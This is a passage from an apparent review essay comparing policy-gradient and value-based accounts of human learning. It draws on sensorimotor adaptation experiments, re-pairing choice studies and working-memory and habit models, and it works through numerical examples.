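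Morehead and colleagues also varied the clamp's angle. In the standard model, a fixed error e produces a final shift of Be/(1 − A), so a 95° clamp should shift the hand nearly 13 times as far as a 7.5° clamp. Across the 60 people with clamps in that range, the clamp's angle had no detectable relation to the size of the aftereffect. Clamps of 135° and 175° had no effect. Over most of the angles tested, people behaved more like learners descending the absolute error, whose slope has the same size however large the error is, than like learners descending the squared error.

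Adaptation also depends on the cerebellum. In another experiment with a 45° clamp, people with cerebellar degeneration shifted by about 5°, while healthy people of similar age shifted by about 12°.

### Mirror-reversed vision

When vision is mirror-reversed, adaptation increases the visible error. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, used this effect to test the prevailing theory that errors update a forward model, which predicts what each command will do and which the brain uses to plan movements. The alternative is that errors change the policy directly. Growing errors alone can't distinguish the two theories, because a learner whose forward model could represent only shifts would also get worse. But the theories predict different patterns of failure, and people's behaviour matched direct policy learning rather than the forward-model theory,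 according to an earlier version of the study, *Implicit adaptation is driven by direct policy updates rather than forward-model-based learning* (2020).

The "direct policy learning" that Hadjiosif and colleagues describe uses different information from policy-gradient reinforcement learning, despite the similar name. It changes the policy based on the size and direction of a visible error, while REINFORCE changes it based on a reward.

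In simulations, Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa*, found that three algorithms (REINFORCE, a value-based one and a model-based one) kept improving when the mirror reversal began, whereas people get worse. The model-based algorithm avoided getting worse because it calculated each correction from the outcome its model predicted, not from the outcome it observed.

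Garibbo and colleagues then built an algorithm that multiplies the observed error by a learned estimate of dy/du. Its performance got worse under the mirror, as people's does, and recovered once the estimate changed sign. To match people's results more closely, the researchers made the estimate change much more slowly and limited the effect of large errors. The close fit is therefore partly due to these adjustments, but the rule alone produces the initial change in the wrong direction.

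Their algorithm, model-based deterministic policy gradients, is a policy-gradient method in the broad sense that it estimates how reward would change with the policy. It makes this estimate using a model of how actions move the cursor, whereas REINFORCE uses only rewards. In the same broad sense, a person adapting to rotated vision may be following a policy gradient. When her vision is mirrored instead, she follows a wrong estimate of the gradient, and her expected return falls.

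The brain need not calculate the estimate explicitly. *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* explores how the brain might learn from the corrections people make during a movement. Someone who learned this way would change her future movements in the direction of her corrections, so if a mirror initially made her correct the wrong way, she would learn the wrong way too.

### Other things adaptation might improve

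One defence of adaptation is that it is nearly always right. Outside laboratories and mirrors, a hand that moves left also appears to move left, so assuming the sign of dy/du rarely causes errors and saves the learner from estimating it. This could make adaptation a good rule over a lifetime, but not every change a person makes in a particular task is a step towards more reward in that task.

Adaptation could instead be improving something internal, such as the agreement between the senses. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* proposes that seeing the cursor shifts proprioception, the sense of where one's body is, so that the hand feels closer to the cursor than it is. In this account, adaptation then moves the hand until it feels on target.

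A simplified version explains several findings. Suppose a person feels her hand to be where the cursor is, except that the cursor can shift the felt position by at most 15°. If she ignores a clamp of 7.5°, 45° or 95°, she will shift her hand 15° the other way and stop. If she ignores an ordinary 7.5° rotation, she will stop at 7.5°, because the cursor is then on the target. Morehead and colleagues found this difference between small clamps and small rotations. Under a mirror, a hand slightly to the right of the target will seem to be on the left, so she will move it further right until it is 15° from the target. This fits Garibbo and colleagues' observation that errors under a mirror grow at first and then level off.

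The 15° limit comes from the data, and the simplified version doesn't explain why the largest clamps had no effect. But Izawa and Shadmehr's experiment gives the account some independent support. People who trained with a rotated cursor misjudged where their hand was, while those who learned from hits and misses did not.

If this account is right, adaptation improves something that a person may not care about. The people in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment wanted to hit a target, and feeling that their hand was in the right place didn't help them do that.

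### Learning to work in a mirror

People learn to draw in a mirror, dentists learn to drill teeth they see in one, and humans and monkeys can learn to get around in reversing prisms, as *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* points out. The paper argues that the brain can use sensory feedback to revise its estimate of how commands affect errors. This would explain why reversals are harder to learn than shifts or magnification, which leave the sign of the estimate correct. In the paper's experiment, people practised arm movements with reversed and rotated feedback. They learned to correct course when a target jumped during a reach, often without first moving the wrong way.

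Other researchers give more credit to deliberate strategy. The best-known mirror-drawing study involved H.M., a patient who couldn't form lasting conscious memories but still improved from one session to the next. His case seemed to show that such skills develop without conscious thought. Tsay et al. (2024) reply that he may have used explicit strategies within each session and later forgotten them, and they argue that explicit learning drives most of the improvement in mirror drawing. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, measured deliberate aiming separately from implicit learning over five days and found that the implicit learning levelled off despite the extra practice. This makes it unlikely that implicit adaptation simply replaces strategy as people practise.

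REINFORCE could also learn mirrored control, since a mirror doesn't change which movements earn more reward. But *Indirect feedback hinders explicit sensorimotor adaptation* gives a reason to doubt that people mainly learn it this way. In one experiment with mirror reversal, 50 people saw their errors directly and another 71 received numerical feedback. The researchers classed 42 of the first group (84%) as learners, but only 33 of the second (46%). If people used only the size of the error as a score, both groups should have done equally well, provided that the number was as easy to take in as the sight of the cursor. The difference fits better with people working out a strategy from what they see.

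### How reward affects adaptation

Although adaptation doesn't move toward higher expected reward in these tasks, success and failure can still influence it. The evidence is mixed. *The influence of task outcome on implicit motor learning* describes a 2018 experiment by Leow and colleagues, who moved the target during the reach so that a rotated cursor either hit or missed it. People adapted less when the cursor hit. A hit might reinforce the movement just made and so limit change, or it might reduce the response to the sensory error. Other studies found that rewards either sped up learning or did not affect its speed.

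Sugiyama, Schweighofer and Izawa (2023), in *Reinforcement learning establishes a minimal metacognitive process*, propose that reward adjusts the settings of adaptation, the retention A and the learning rate B, by policy gradient. Their rules are

ΔA = η n r x / σ²

ΔB = η n r e / σ²

where n is the random part of the latest change in the movement, σ² is the variance of that randomness, r is the reward that follows, and η is a learning rate, which may differ between the two rules. These are the REINFORCE rules for a bell-curve policy, with a baseline of zero. If someone happens to correct an error more than usual and then earns a high reward, B increases, and she will correct future errors more strongly.

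Sugiyama and colleagues tested this in 80 people, using pairs of reaches. In the first reach of each pair, they secretly rotated the cursor by 5° and moved the target so that the cursor still seemed to hit. In the second, they hid the cursor and gave a score worth money, based on how far the hand had shifted. Half the participants scored better for shifting more and half for shifting less, so the size of the visible error did not indicate which change would earn more.

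For the 40 people whose scores were losses, the learning rate and retention both changed in the direction that reduced the losses. These changes also appeared in separate trials with a 7° rotation and no scores. For the 40 people whose scores were gains, retention differed between the two reward schemes but the learning rate did not, and those rewarded for shifting more showed no clear improvement in their scores.

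This is some of the more direct evidence that people follow something like a policy gradient in movement, but it concerns how strongly they adapt, not which way they move after an error. It also doesn't show which learning rule people use, because any process that gradually favours settings that earn higher scores could produce the same differences between groups. Adding a constant to every score leaves the average policy-gradient step unchanged, so a policy gradient alone doesn't explain why losses changed the learning rate and gains didn't. Sugiyama and colleagues accounted for this by estimating separate learning rates for the two experiments.

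Deliberate strategies may also affect adaptation by removing errors that would otherwise drive it. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* argues that strategy and adaptation both respond to errors in hitting the target, so more of one leaves less error to drive the other. Morehead and colleagues' data put some limits on this idea. Their compensating group aimed about 30° away from the target, which left 15° of the rotation for adaptation, compared with 45° for the group that ignored the cursor. If adaptation were proportional to the remaining error, the compensating group's aftereffect would have been a third as large, or about 9° smaller. It was only 1.8° smaller, with a 95% interval from 7° smaller to 4.3° larger. However, the clamp results suggest that errors of 15° and 45° may have the same effect, so competition could still matter when errors are smaller.

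An unrelated task can change how much people adapt. *Automatic, but not autonomous*, a preprint, found that people adapted slightly more early on when they also had to watch a rapid stream of images for targets. The increase was larger and lasted longer when they received feedback on their responses to the images. It suggests that arousal may make the cerebellum respond more strongly to errors. If so, feedback in one task could speed up adaptation in another without indicating which movements succeeded.

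Movement errors may also affect how people learn from reward. Therrien and Wong suggest that sensory errors help people decide whether a disappointing result came from a bad choice or a good choice carried out badly. They cite an experiment by McDougle and colleagues in which people reached for one of two targets that paid different amounts, and sometimes received false feedback about whether they had hit it. Healthy people could tell whether they or the experimenters were responsible for an unexpected result, but people with cerebellar degeneration could not. A simple REINFORCE learner would also have trouble, since it would become less likely to repeat a good choice after a clumsy reach.

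## Repeated choices: learned values or directly adjusted preferences

In most psychology experiments on learning from reward, people choose by making a simple movement, such as pressing one of two buttons. They find out whether they are rewarded, then choose again. A button press is hard to get wrong, so a disappointing result reflects the option chosen rather than a clumsy movement. For these tasks, the main alternative explanation to policy-gradient learning is value-based learning.

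### Two learners on the same trials

Suppose two learners choose between options A and B, both with a learning rate of 0.4. The value learner starts with a reward estimate of 0.5 for each option. After each choice, it moves the chosen option's estimate 40% of the way to the reward. It turns the estimates into choice probabilities with a softmax whose slope, the number that multiplies each estimate, is 1. The policy-gradient learner starts with a preference of 0 for each option and has a fixed baseline of 0.5.

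Both learners choose A and receive a reward of 1. The value learner's estimate for A rises to 0.7. The policy-gradient learner's preferences move to 0.1 and −0.1, as in the first section's example. The gap between the options is 0.2 for both learners, so each has a 55% chance of choosing A next. If they then choose B and receive another reward, the chance of choosing A returns to 50% for the value learner but falls to 49.5% for the policy-gradient learner. The policy-gradient learner ends slightly lower because it reinforces the less likely choice slightly more.

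| Trials so far | Chance of choosing A, value learner | Chance of choosing A, policy-gradient learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| A rewarded once | 55% | 55% |
| A rewarded, then B rewarded | 50% | 49.5% |
| A rewarded ten times in a row | 62% | 79% |

An experimenter would need tens of thousands of choices to detect a difference of half a percentage point. The gap in the last row is larger because the value learner's estimate can't rise above 1, whereas the preference keeps growing as long as the rewards beat the baseline. But researchers have to estimate a person's softmax slope from the same choices, and a slope of 2.7 would bring the value learner to 79% as well. It would then respond too strongly to the first reward (63% instead of 55%), but that is easy to miss in noisy data. The preference also levels off if the baseline follows recent rewards.

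In Lindig-León and colleagues' movement games, both kinds of learner explained people's left-or-right choices equally well. Experiments are more informative when they reveal the reward the other option would have given, put familiar options into new pairs, or vary the size of the rewards.

### The option not chosen

When A yields a reward, the policy-gradient learner lowers its preference for B, even though it has learned nothing about B. The value learner does not change its estimate for B. This difference is invisible while A and B are the only options, because choice depends only on the gap between the two preferences or the two estimates.

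A third option would help distinguish the two learners. Suppose that after the ten rewarded choices of A, the experimenter offers B together with a new option that has the same initial value or preference as A and B had. The value learner chooses B half the time and the policy-gradient learner only 34% of the time. A person who chose B less than half the time might still be a value learner, since a value learner whose estimates fade for options it hasn't tried lately could also choose B less often.

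The two accounts are easier to tell apart when people see the outcomes of both options. On some trials, a person chooses A, which pays, and sees that B would have paid too. If they keep track of what each option pays, they should raise both estimates. They should change nothing if they learn only which option is better, because the two outcomes were equal.

*Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update* (Li and Daw, 2011) used this design with functional MRI, which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Participants repeatedly chose between two options that paid with different probabilities, and saw both outcomes after each choice. The response in the striatum followed the difference between the reward they received and the one they missed. Participants' choices also suggested that they updated their preferences for the two options in opposite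 directions. Li and Daw concluded that the striatum's signals are better suited to adjusting a policy than to predicting values.

*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017) reports brain scans of 24 people doing a very similar task. The striatal response again rose when the chosen option was rewarded and fell when the other option would have been. But it also fell when people had reason to expect the chosen option to be much better than the other. Li and Daw had found no sign of expected values anywhere in the brain, even with lenient statistical thresholds. Klein and colleagues call this discrepancy surprising and suggest that it may come from the analysis, since they examined a region chosen in advance rather than relying on a search of the whole brain.

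The discrepancy matters because the two learning rules differ on exactly this point. Let p be the probability of choosing A, and let r_A and r_B be the two outcomes. When the learner sees both, it can calculate that trial's gradient exactly, and the preference for A changes by

α p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B)

Nothing is subtracted from the difference in outcomes. The relative-value learner that Klein and colleagues propose stores one number for each pair, the expected advantage V of A over B, and changes it by

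α [ (r_A − r_B) − V ]

A response to the outcomes alone therefore fits the policy gradient, while a response that also falls as V rises fits the relative-value learner. The separation isn't perfect, because the policy-gradient step shrinks as a choice becomes nearly certain, and a regression that treats the parts of the signal as additive could make this shrinkage look like a subtracted expectation. The evidence for the expectation was also uneven. When Klein and colleagues split it into separate expectations for the two options, the effect of the chosen option's expectation was not significant after their statistical correction (P = 0.107).

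They found no brain region that tracked the absolute values of both options, although they note that such values might exist too briefly for MRI to detect. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, which used high-resolution scans of 39 people, reports signs of both kinds of learning. Its results fit an actor–critic mechanism working with a separate mechanism that learns action values. In mice, *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* found that direct policy learning explained behaviour better than value learning. The human scans show that the striatum responds to relative outcomes, but they can't rule out that the brain stores values.

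### Familiar options in new pairs

Klein and colleagues also tested what people had learned by offering the options in new combinations. They give the example of a diner who has always tasted a middling wine alongside terrible ones, and an excellent wine alongside others just as good. If she remembers how each wine compared with the wines she tasted with it, she may pick the middling one when a new restaurant offers both.

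In the first two experiments, with 30 and 24 people, participants learned to choose between abstract symbols that paid three cents with fixed probabilities. They always saw the outcomes of both symbols. After 30 trials with each pair, the experimenters switched to new combinations without warning. The first choice from each new pair is the most informative, because people haven't yet learned anything about that combination.

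One test combined two symbols whose payout rates differed by 20 percentage points but which had beaten, or lost to, their old partners by the same margin. People showed no preference on the first trial. In a second test, the two symbols had paid equally often, and people preferred the one whose old partner had been much worse (P = 0.0001 in the first experiment and 0.035 in the second). In a third experiment, 21 people chose a symbol that paid 60% of the time over one that paid 80%. The 60% symbol's old partner had paid only 10% of the time, while the 80% symbol's had paid 70%.

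A learner with absolute values would have made none of these choices. On the first trials of the first two experiments, the absolute-value model assigned average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.42 to the symbols people chose, which is worse than guessing. The relative-value model assigned them 0.62 and 0.63.

Klein and colleagues argue that policy learning can't explain these results either. In their view, a new pair requires a new policy, so people should have gone back to choosing at random. That would explain people's indifference in the first test but not their preferences in the other two.

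Whether this follows depends on what the policy's parameters describe. Klein and colleagues are right if a person stores a separate choice probability for every pair. But a softmax policy can also store one preference per symbol and use it whenever that symbol appears, which gives a definite prediction about new pairs. Each update raises one preference in a pair and lowers the other by the same amount, so a symbol's preference is always half the difference between its own preference and its partner's, and doesn't reflect how rewarding the pair was overall.

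The size of the gap follows from the average update. If the two symbols' reward probabilities differ by Δ, then after n trials the gap d satisfies, to a good approximation,

d + sinh d = αΔn

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. Take the third experiment, with 40 trials per pair and a learning rate of 0.4. For the pair that paid 60% and 10% of the time, the right-hand side is 8 and the gap is 2.42, which gives the better symbol a preference of 1.21. For the pair that paid 80% and 70%, it is 1.6 and the gap is 0.76, so the better symbol has a preference of 0.38. When the two better symbols meet, the learner chooses the one that pays less about 70% of the time.

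| Chances of reward in the new pair | Old partners' chances | Learner with absolute values | Policy-gradient learner with one preference per symbol | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.3 | prefers the first | no preference | no preference |
| 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.5 | prefers the first | no preference | no preference |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.2 and 0.5 | no preference | chooses the first 62% of the time | preferred the first |
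| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.1 and 0.7 | prefers the second | chooses the first 70% of the time | preferred the first |

A policy-gradient learner of this kind therefore shows the same pattern as people in all four cases, but it might not predict choices better than other models when each is fitted to the data. Klein and colleagues fitted a closely related actor–critic model, and it poorly predicted the first choices from the new pairs.

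They also checked whether people merely favoured the symbols they had chosen most often before, and found no reliable relationship. Both a policy-gradient learner and their own relative-value learner should show one, because the same preferences govern earlier and later choices. But each person in these experiments made only one first choice from each new pair, so the relationship would have been hard to detect.

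These results matter to anyone who infers what people want from their choices. The person had learned each preference in a setting where it served her well, but an observer who saw only the last choice in the table would wrongly conclude that the first symbol paid more or that she didn't care about money.

### The case for learning without values

The idea that people might learn by gradient ascent without storing values appears in earlier reviews, such as *The misbehavior of reinforcement learning*. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) argue in *Value-free reinforcement learning* that policy-gradient models explain a range of recent behavioural and neural findings more simply than value-based models do.

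In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) dispute the belief that the brain rates everything on a single scale. Many neuroscientists expect to find that scale in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Hayden and Niv point out that a thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without working out what either is worth. They also describe a study in which neurons in this region responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. A neuron that encoded the reward's worth would have responded equally in both cases.

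They use an example with four actions, which yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, to show how little a learned policy may reveal about value. An actor–critic learner may come to choose the third action every time, with final weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is the best possible behaviour, but nobody could recover the amounts of juice from the weights. The fourth action has a weight of 0, like the first two, even though it yields as much juice as the third.

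Hayden and Niv's main behavioural evidence is another re-pairing experiment, published by Palminteri and colleagues in 2015. People learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. Later they chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to choose the latter, even though it sometimes lost. Hayden and Niv conclude that people had learned a policy, because that option had been the preferred one in its original pair and the other had not.

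Hayden and Niv thus count re-pairing as evidence for policy learning, while Klein and colleagues count it as evidence against. They disagree because Hayden and Niv assume a policy in which the preference for an option carries over to new pairs, and Klein and colleagues assume one in which it doesn't.

Value-based learners can also produce these choices if their values depend on context. Palminteri and colleagues' model learns the average value of each context and values each option relative to that average. In Klein and colleagues' third experiment, the symbols that paid 60% and 10% of the time average 35%, so the better one has a centred value of +0.25. The other pair averages 75%, and its better symbol has a centred value of only +0.05. A learner who compares centred values will therefore choose the 60% symbol over the better symbol of the other pair, even though it paid less often, as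 people did. When Klein and colleagues fitted Palminteri and colleagues' model, it described the original learning in their first experiment better than their own model did, but it did not predict the first choices from the new pairs well.

*Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* combines centring with range adaptation, in which the learner rescales rewards to the range available in the context. It concludes that these adjustments help people learn but can leave them with irrational preferences. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* keeps the ordinary value-learning rule and attributes such effects to intrinsic rewards, which come from the learner, not the experimenter. Hayden and Niv themselves accept that range normalisation can explain some of the effects they cite, including how adding a "decoy"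 option can shift people's choice between two others.

Varying the size of the rewards would help distinguish these accounts. Suppose the two options in one pair pay €1 with probabilities of 75% and 25%, and the two options in another pair pay 10 cents with the same probabilities. After 30 trials with each pair, the experimenter offers new combinations. The table shows how likely a policy-gradient learner and two value learners are to choose the option with the €1 prize. The policy-gradient learner has a learning rate of 0.4 and follows its average updates. The value learners have accurate estimates and a softmax slope of 1.

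| New choice | Absolute values | Values scaled to each pair's range | Policy gradient, one preference per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 at 75%, or 10 cents at 75% | 66% | 50% | 71% |
| €1 at 25%, or 10 cents at 75% | 54% | 38% | 23% |

The first choice tests whether people retain anything about the size of the prizes. The policy-gradient learner does, because larger prizes push its preferences further apart. The second choice tests whether people are less likely to choose an option because it was the worse of its pair. A person who preferred the €1 option in the first choice and the 10-cent option in the second would fit the policy-gradient learner and neither of the others.

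However, a value learner who centred the rewards and only partly rescaled them could make the same two choices. A policy-gradient learner might also rescale its rewards before using them, and would then be indifferent in the first choice. Range adaptation changes how a person perceives a reward, and either kind of learner could have it.

### What a policy gradient still has to evaluate

The objection that Fox and Loewenstein raise, that a policy-gradient learner still has to evaluate its actions, is easiest to see when those actions have delayed consequences. The policy gradient is then

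∇J = E[ Q(s, a) ∇log π(a|s) ]

where s is the situation and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and following the current policy afterwards. Situations count here by how often the learner meets them, with later ones discounted. Q is the same quantity that a value-based learner estimates. The return that REINFORCE uses is a single noisy sample of it.

In a bandit task this sample is just the reward, and Fox and Loewenstein think the popularity of such tasks has encouraged the belief that policy gradients don't involve value. They call the value estimate "volatile" because the learner uses it for one update and then discards it. A value-based learner stores its value estimates instead, and works out a policy from them whenever it has to act. Both kinds of learner alternate between evaluating their current behaviour and improving it.

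*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* also disputes that policy-gradient methods bypass value, but it accepts that the brain may well use these methods, especially for routine actions.

The two sides partly mean different things by "value". Hayden and Niv say they are discussing the worth of a single item on a universal scale, not the expected sum of future rewards. A learner can estimate that sum without placing oranges and cars on one lasting scale. But Fox and Loewenstein's argument counts against the claim that a policy-gradient model is simpler because it needs no evaluation.

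The argument from simplicity also depends on whether simplicity means fewer fitted parameters or less memory. A value-based model may need an extra fitted parameter to turn values into choices, which makes it look more complex statistically. But a REINFORCE learner has to store a whole sequence of situations and actions until the return is available, while a value learner can update after every step. Some policy-gradient methods avoid storing the sequence by keeping a fading trace of recent actions.

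Tasks with several steps can show which kind of evaluation people use. Suppose a person chooses between a left and a right corridor, each leading to a room. She has learned that each room gives a prize half the time. The experimenter then repeatedly places her directly in the left room, and she learns that it now gives a prize 90% of the time. On her next full trial, she happens to take the left corridor and wins nothing.

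A value learner that updates one step at a time raises its estimate for the left corridor when it reaches the room, before the prize is decided. With a learning rate of 0.4, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.66, which makes the learner more likely to choose that corridor. The unlucky result then changes only its estimate for the room. REINFORCE uses the return of 0, so with a baseline of 0.5 its chance of choosing the left corridor falls from 50% to 45%. An actor–critic learner would become more likely to choose the left corridor, as the value learner does, because its critic has learned what the room is worth. A planner would favour the left corridor even before this trial.

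Fox and Loewenstein want researchers to ask questions such as whether people learn from stored predictions or complete outcomes, and whether they update after each step or at the end. They also want more scrutiny of the assumption that people maximise a discounted sum of rewards. For example, someone might judge a holiday by its best day. The worth of each day then depends on the others, so the usual method of adding up the days' values fails. A policy-gradient method could still work if the person can rate the whole holiday.

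### Where the two families coincide

Fox and Loewenstein note that the two families generally reach the same best policy, and that in some cases they also approach it in corresponding ways.

One involves the natural gradient. For a softmax with one preference per option, the average natural-gradient step widens the gap between the preferences for A and B by α(r_A − r_B), whatever the current probabilities, where r_A and r_B now stand for the options' average rewards. After n steps from equal preferences, the gap is αn(r_A − r_B). A value learner who knew both averages and had a softmax slope of αn would choose each option with the same probability. With a learning rate of 0.4 and options that pay 70% and 50% of the time, both learners would choose the better option about 92% of the time after 30 steps. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether a person is still adjusting preferences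 or already knows both averages and is becoming more decisive.

The other case involves a learner that gains something from keeping its choices varied. Suppose that it maximises its average reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy, which is a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. The best policy then satisfies

log π(a) = r(a)/τ − c

where c is the same for every option on offer. This is the policy of a value learner with accurate estimates and a softmax slope of 1/τ. The preferences now do contain values, in units of τ, but only up to the constant c.

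Re-pairing the options tests that constant. In Klein and colleagues' third experiment, a value learner would store 0.6 and 0.1 for one pair and 0.8 and 0.7 for the other. The policy-gradient learner with the entropy bonus would end up with preferences of ±0.25/τ and ±0.05/τ. If the value learner's slope is 1/τ, the two learners have the same choice probabilities within the original pairs, so no amount of data from those pairs can distinguish them. When the 0.6 option is paired with the 0.8 option, the value learner favors the 0.8 option, while the policy-gradient learner favors the 0.6 option, as people did.

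A value learner that centres its estimates on each pair's average also makes that choice, and with the same slope, it does so with exactly the same probability. Re-pairing can therefore rule out a memory for absolute payoffs, but it can't by itself identify a policy gradient. No one seems yet to have fitted a policy-gradient learner with one preference per option, alongside centred and range-adapted values, to human choices in an experiment that varies both the options' old partners and the size of the rewards.

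## Choices guided by working memory, inferred rules and heuristics

Value learners and policy-gradient learners both adjust their choices in small steps after each reward, but people often change them all at once. Someone who presses a key in response to a picture and sees the word "correct" can remember the answer and get it right next time. People also plan, follow rules of thumb and act on theories about how a task works. A researcher who fits only slow learning rules to such choices may mistake a good memory for a high learning rate.

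### Learning two pictures or six

*How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?* (Collins and Frank, 2012) describes a task designed to separate memory from slower learning. People see pictures one at a time, press one of three keys for each and find out whether they were right. Every block has new pictures, and the number of pictures in a block, called the set size, usually ranges from two to six.

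A learner that keeps separate values or preferences for each picture learns as much from five attempts at a picture in a large set as in a small one. Working memory can store only a few items and soon loses them, so people who rely on it should need more attempts per picture when the set is large or when many trials separate two appearances of the same picture.

Both effects appeared. People were close to perfect almost immediately with small sets but improved gradually with larger ones. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning*, which tested 92 people, also reports that accuracy rose more steeply with practice when sets were smaller. Collins and Frank could not explain their results with reinforcement learning alone, even when they gave the model a separate learning system for each set size.

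Their solution was to combine two learners. In later versions of the model, the probability of pressing a key is

w × (probability from working memory) + (1 − w) × (probability from the slow learner)

where w falls once the set exceeds the person's memory capacity. If a person can hold three pictures and relies on memory 90% of the time when they all fit, w drops from 0.9 to 0.45 in a set of six. A researcher who left out working memory would have to explain her fast learning in small sets with a high learning rate, and her slower learning in large sets with a lower one.

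### A slow process that strengthens mistakes

For years, researchers assumed that the slow learner in this model was reinforcement learning, and some still do, as in *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning*. Collins (2025) challenged that assumption in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, using seven datasets from 594 people, including children and people with schizophrenia.

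She examined people's mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, so a person who learns from the word "incorrect" should avoid the wrong key they have already tried more often. People did this in small sets. In sets of six, their mistakes showed no sensitivity to earlier failures in four of the five datasets that included them. Late in learning, people in two datasets tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often.

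Models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning predicted that people would avoid their past mistakes more than they did when the set of pictures was large. The models overpredicted avoidance even when the slow learner ignored failures completely, because working memory still steered choices away from some mistakes. In the best-fitting model, the slow learner strengthens the link between a picture and a key every time the person presses that key for that picture, whether or not the answer is correct, a process Collins likens to a habit.

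The table shows what different slow learners do after pressing a wrong key for a new picture, when each of the three keys starts with a probability of 33.3%. The value and habit learners have a learning rate of 0.01 and a softmax slope of 25, the slope Collins used. The REINFORCE learners have a learning rate of 0.4.

| Slow learner | Chance of pressing the same wrong key next time |
|---|---|
| Value learner | 31.5% |
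| REINFORCE with a baseline of one-third | 30.4% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline of 0 | 33.3% |
| Habit learner | 37.1% |

A habit learner that strengthens right and wrong keys equally would never improve on its own, but it can improve with help from working memory. Suppose a person chooses among three keys, and working memory supplies the right one half the time. Otherwise she guesses in the first round, and in later rounds presses each key in proportion to how often she pressed it in the previous round. In the first round she is right on 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 67% of trials. In the second she is right on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.67 = 83%, and in the third on 92%. Her habits improve because she repeats choices that working memory made more accurate. In Collins's simulations of a choice between two options, the habit learner's choices came to resemble those of a reinforcement learner, so an experimenter could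 easily confuse the two.

This is a problem for the claim that people's choices follow REINFORCE. People earn more reward with practice, but in this model the gradual part of their learning strengthens wrong keys as well as right ones, and the part that learns to avoid mistakes isn't gradual. Collins didn't fit REINFORCE, since the reinforcement learners in her models store values. A REINFORCE learner with a baseline of −1 would also strengthen wrong keys. One press would raise the chance of choosing a wrong key again from 33% to 43%, and a correct key from 33% to 53%. This learner would still follow the gradient on average, but a person using that baseline would have to expect a result worse than any she could get. In the best-fitting model, right and wrong keys both strengthened towards the same maximum, though wrong ones could do so more slowly, so over a few trials it could look like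 this REINFORCE learner.

Truthful feedback may make reinforcement learning unnecessary, since a single success reveals the answer for good. Collins therefore reanalysed a version of the task in which 34 people received misleading feedback on 8% or 23% of trials. A combination of working memory and habit again fitted best. In this model, however, working memory could average over several outcomes, which makes it a value learner that forgets quickly and works less well in large sets. Whether these people were using reinforcement learning therefore depends partly on whether such a learner counts as reinforcement learning. A model that combined working memory, habit and reinforcement learning fitted worse than memory and habit alone, but it could reproduce the pattern of mistakes, so Collins doesn't rule it out.

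*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* compared six tasks for measuring human habits and found almost no relationship between people's results on them. A slow process that repeats key presses may therefore have little in common with what other researchers call a habit.

### Planning and assumed rules

Reward devaluation is a standard test for planning. Experimenters train an animal to press a lever for food, let it eat its fill and then see whether it still presses. As Shteingart and Loewenstein explain, an animal with moderate training immediately presses less, while one with intensive training at first presses almost as much as before. The moderately trained animal seems to know that the lever brings food and that it doesn't want food now.

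A REINFORCE learner could not cut back immediately, because its preferences change only after it presses the lever and gets a worse result than expected. More training would, however, make its behavior harder to change. If the learner expects a reward of 1 but the food is now worth nothing to it, one press at a learning rate of 0.4 lowers its chance of pressing from 60% to 52% after light training, but only from 95% to 94.8% after heavy training. The results after intensive training therefore fit policy-gradient learning, value learning and habits that ignore outcomes, but the immediate change after moderate training fits none of them.

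Researchers often study planning in people with two-step tasks. A person chooses between two options, A and B. A usually leads to the left room and occasionally to the right one, and B does the reverse. Each room gives a reward with a probability that drifts over time. Suppose the person chooses A, happens to end up in the right room and gets a reward. A simple REINFORCE learner becomes more likely to choose A, because A came before the reward. A planner instead becomes more likely to choose B, which leads to the right room more often.

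Planning and REINFORCE learning can be hard to distinguish after long practice. A REINFORCE learner that treats "I have just won in the right room" as a separate situation could learn to choose B in that situation. Its choices would then look like a planner's, although it would have needed many trials to learn what a planner could work out on the first trial.

People also plan selectively. Shteingart and Loewenstein describe an experiment in which people seemed to stop considering a sequence of moves once it included a large loss, even though later gains might have made up for the loss. An observer could mistake this shortcut for a strong dislike of losses.

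What people learn from a reward depends on what they think the task is. Suppose that two people both learn by REINFORCE, and each presses the left button, then the right one, and wins on the second press. The first person thinks that only the button matters, so the win raises her chance of pressing right again from 50% to 55%. The second thinks that the correct button depends on the last one she pressed, so she learns only that right is a good choice after left. Her chance of pressing right again is still 50%, and if she then wins by pressing left after right, she will start to alternate.

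Shteingart and Loewenstein cite evidence that instructions can change behaviour considerably even when they contain no information about the rewards, perhaps because the instructions change how many different situations people think the task contains. They add that people can misunderstand a task despite precise instructions, because they don't trust the experimenter, don't pay attention or forget. Outside the laboratory, professional basketball players seem to generalise too much from the results of their shots.

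### Staying after a win, or leaving

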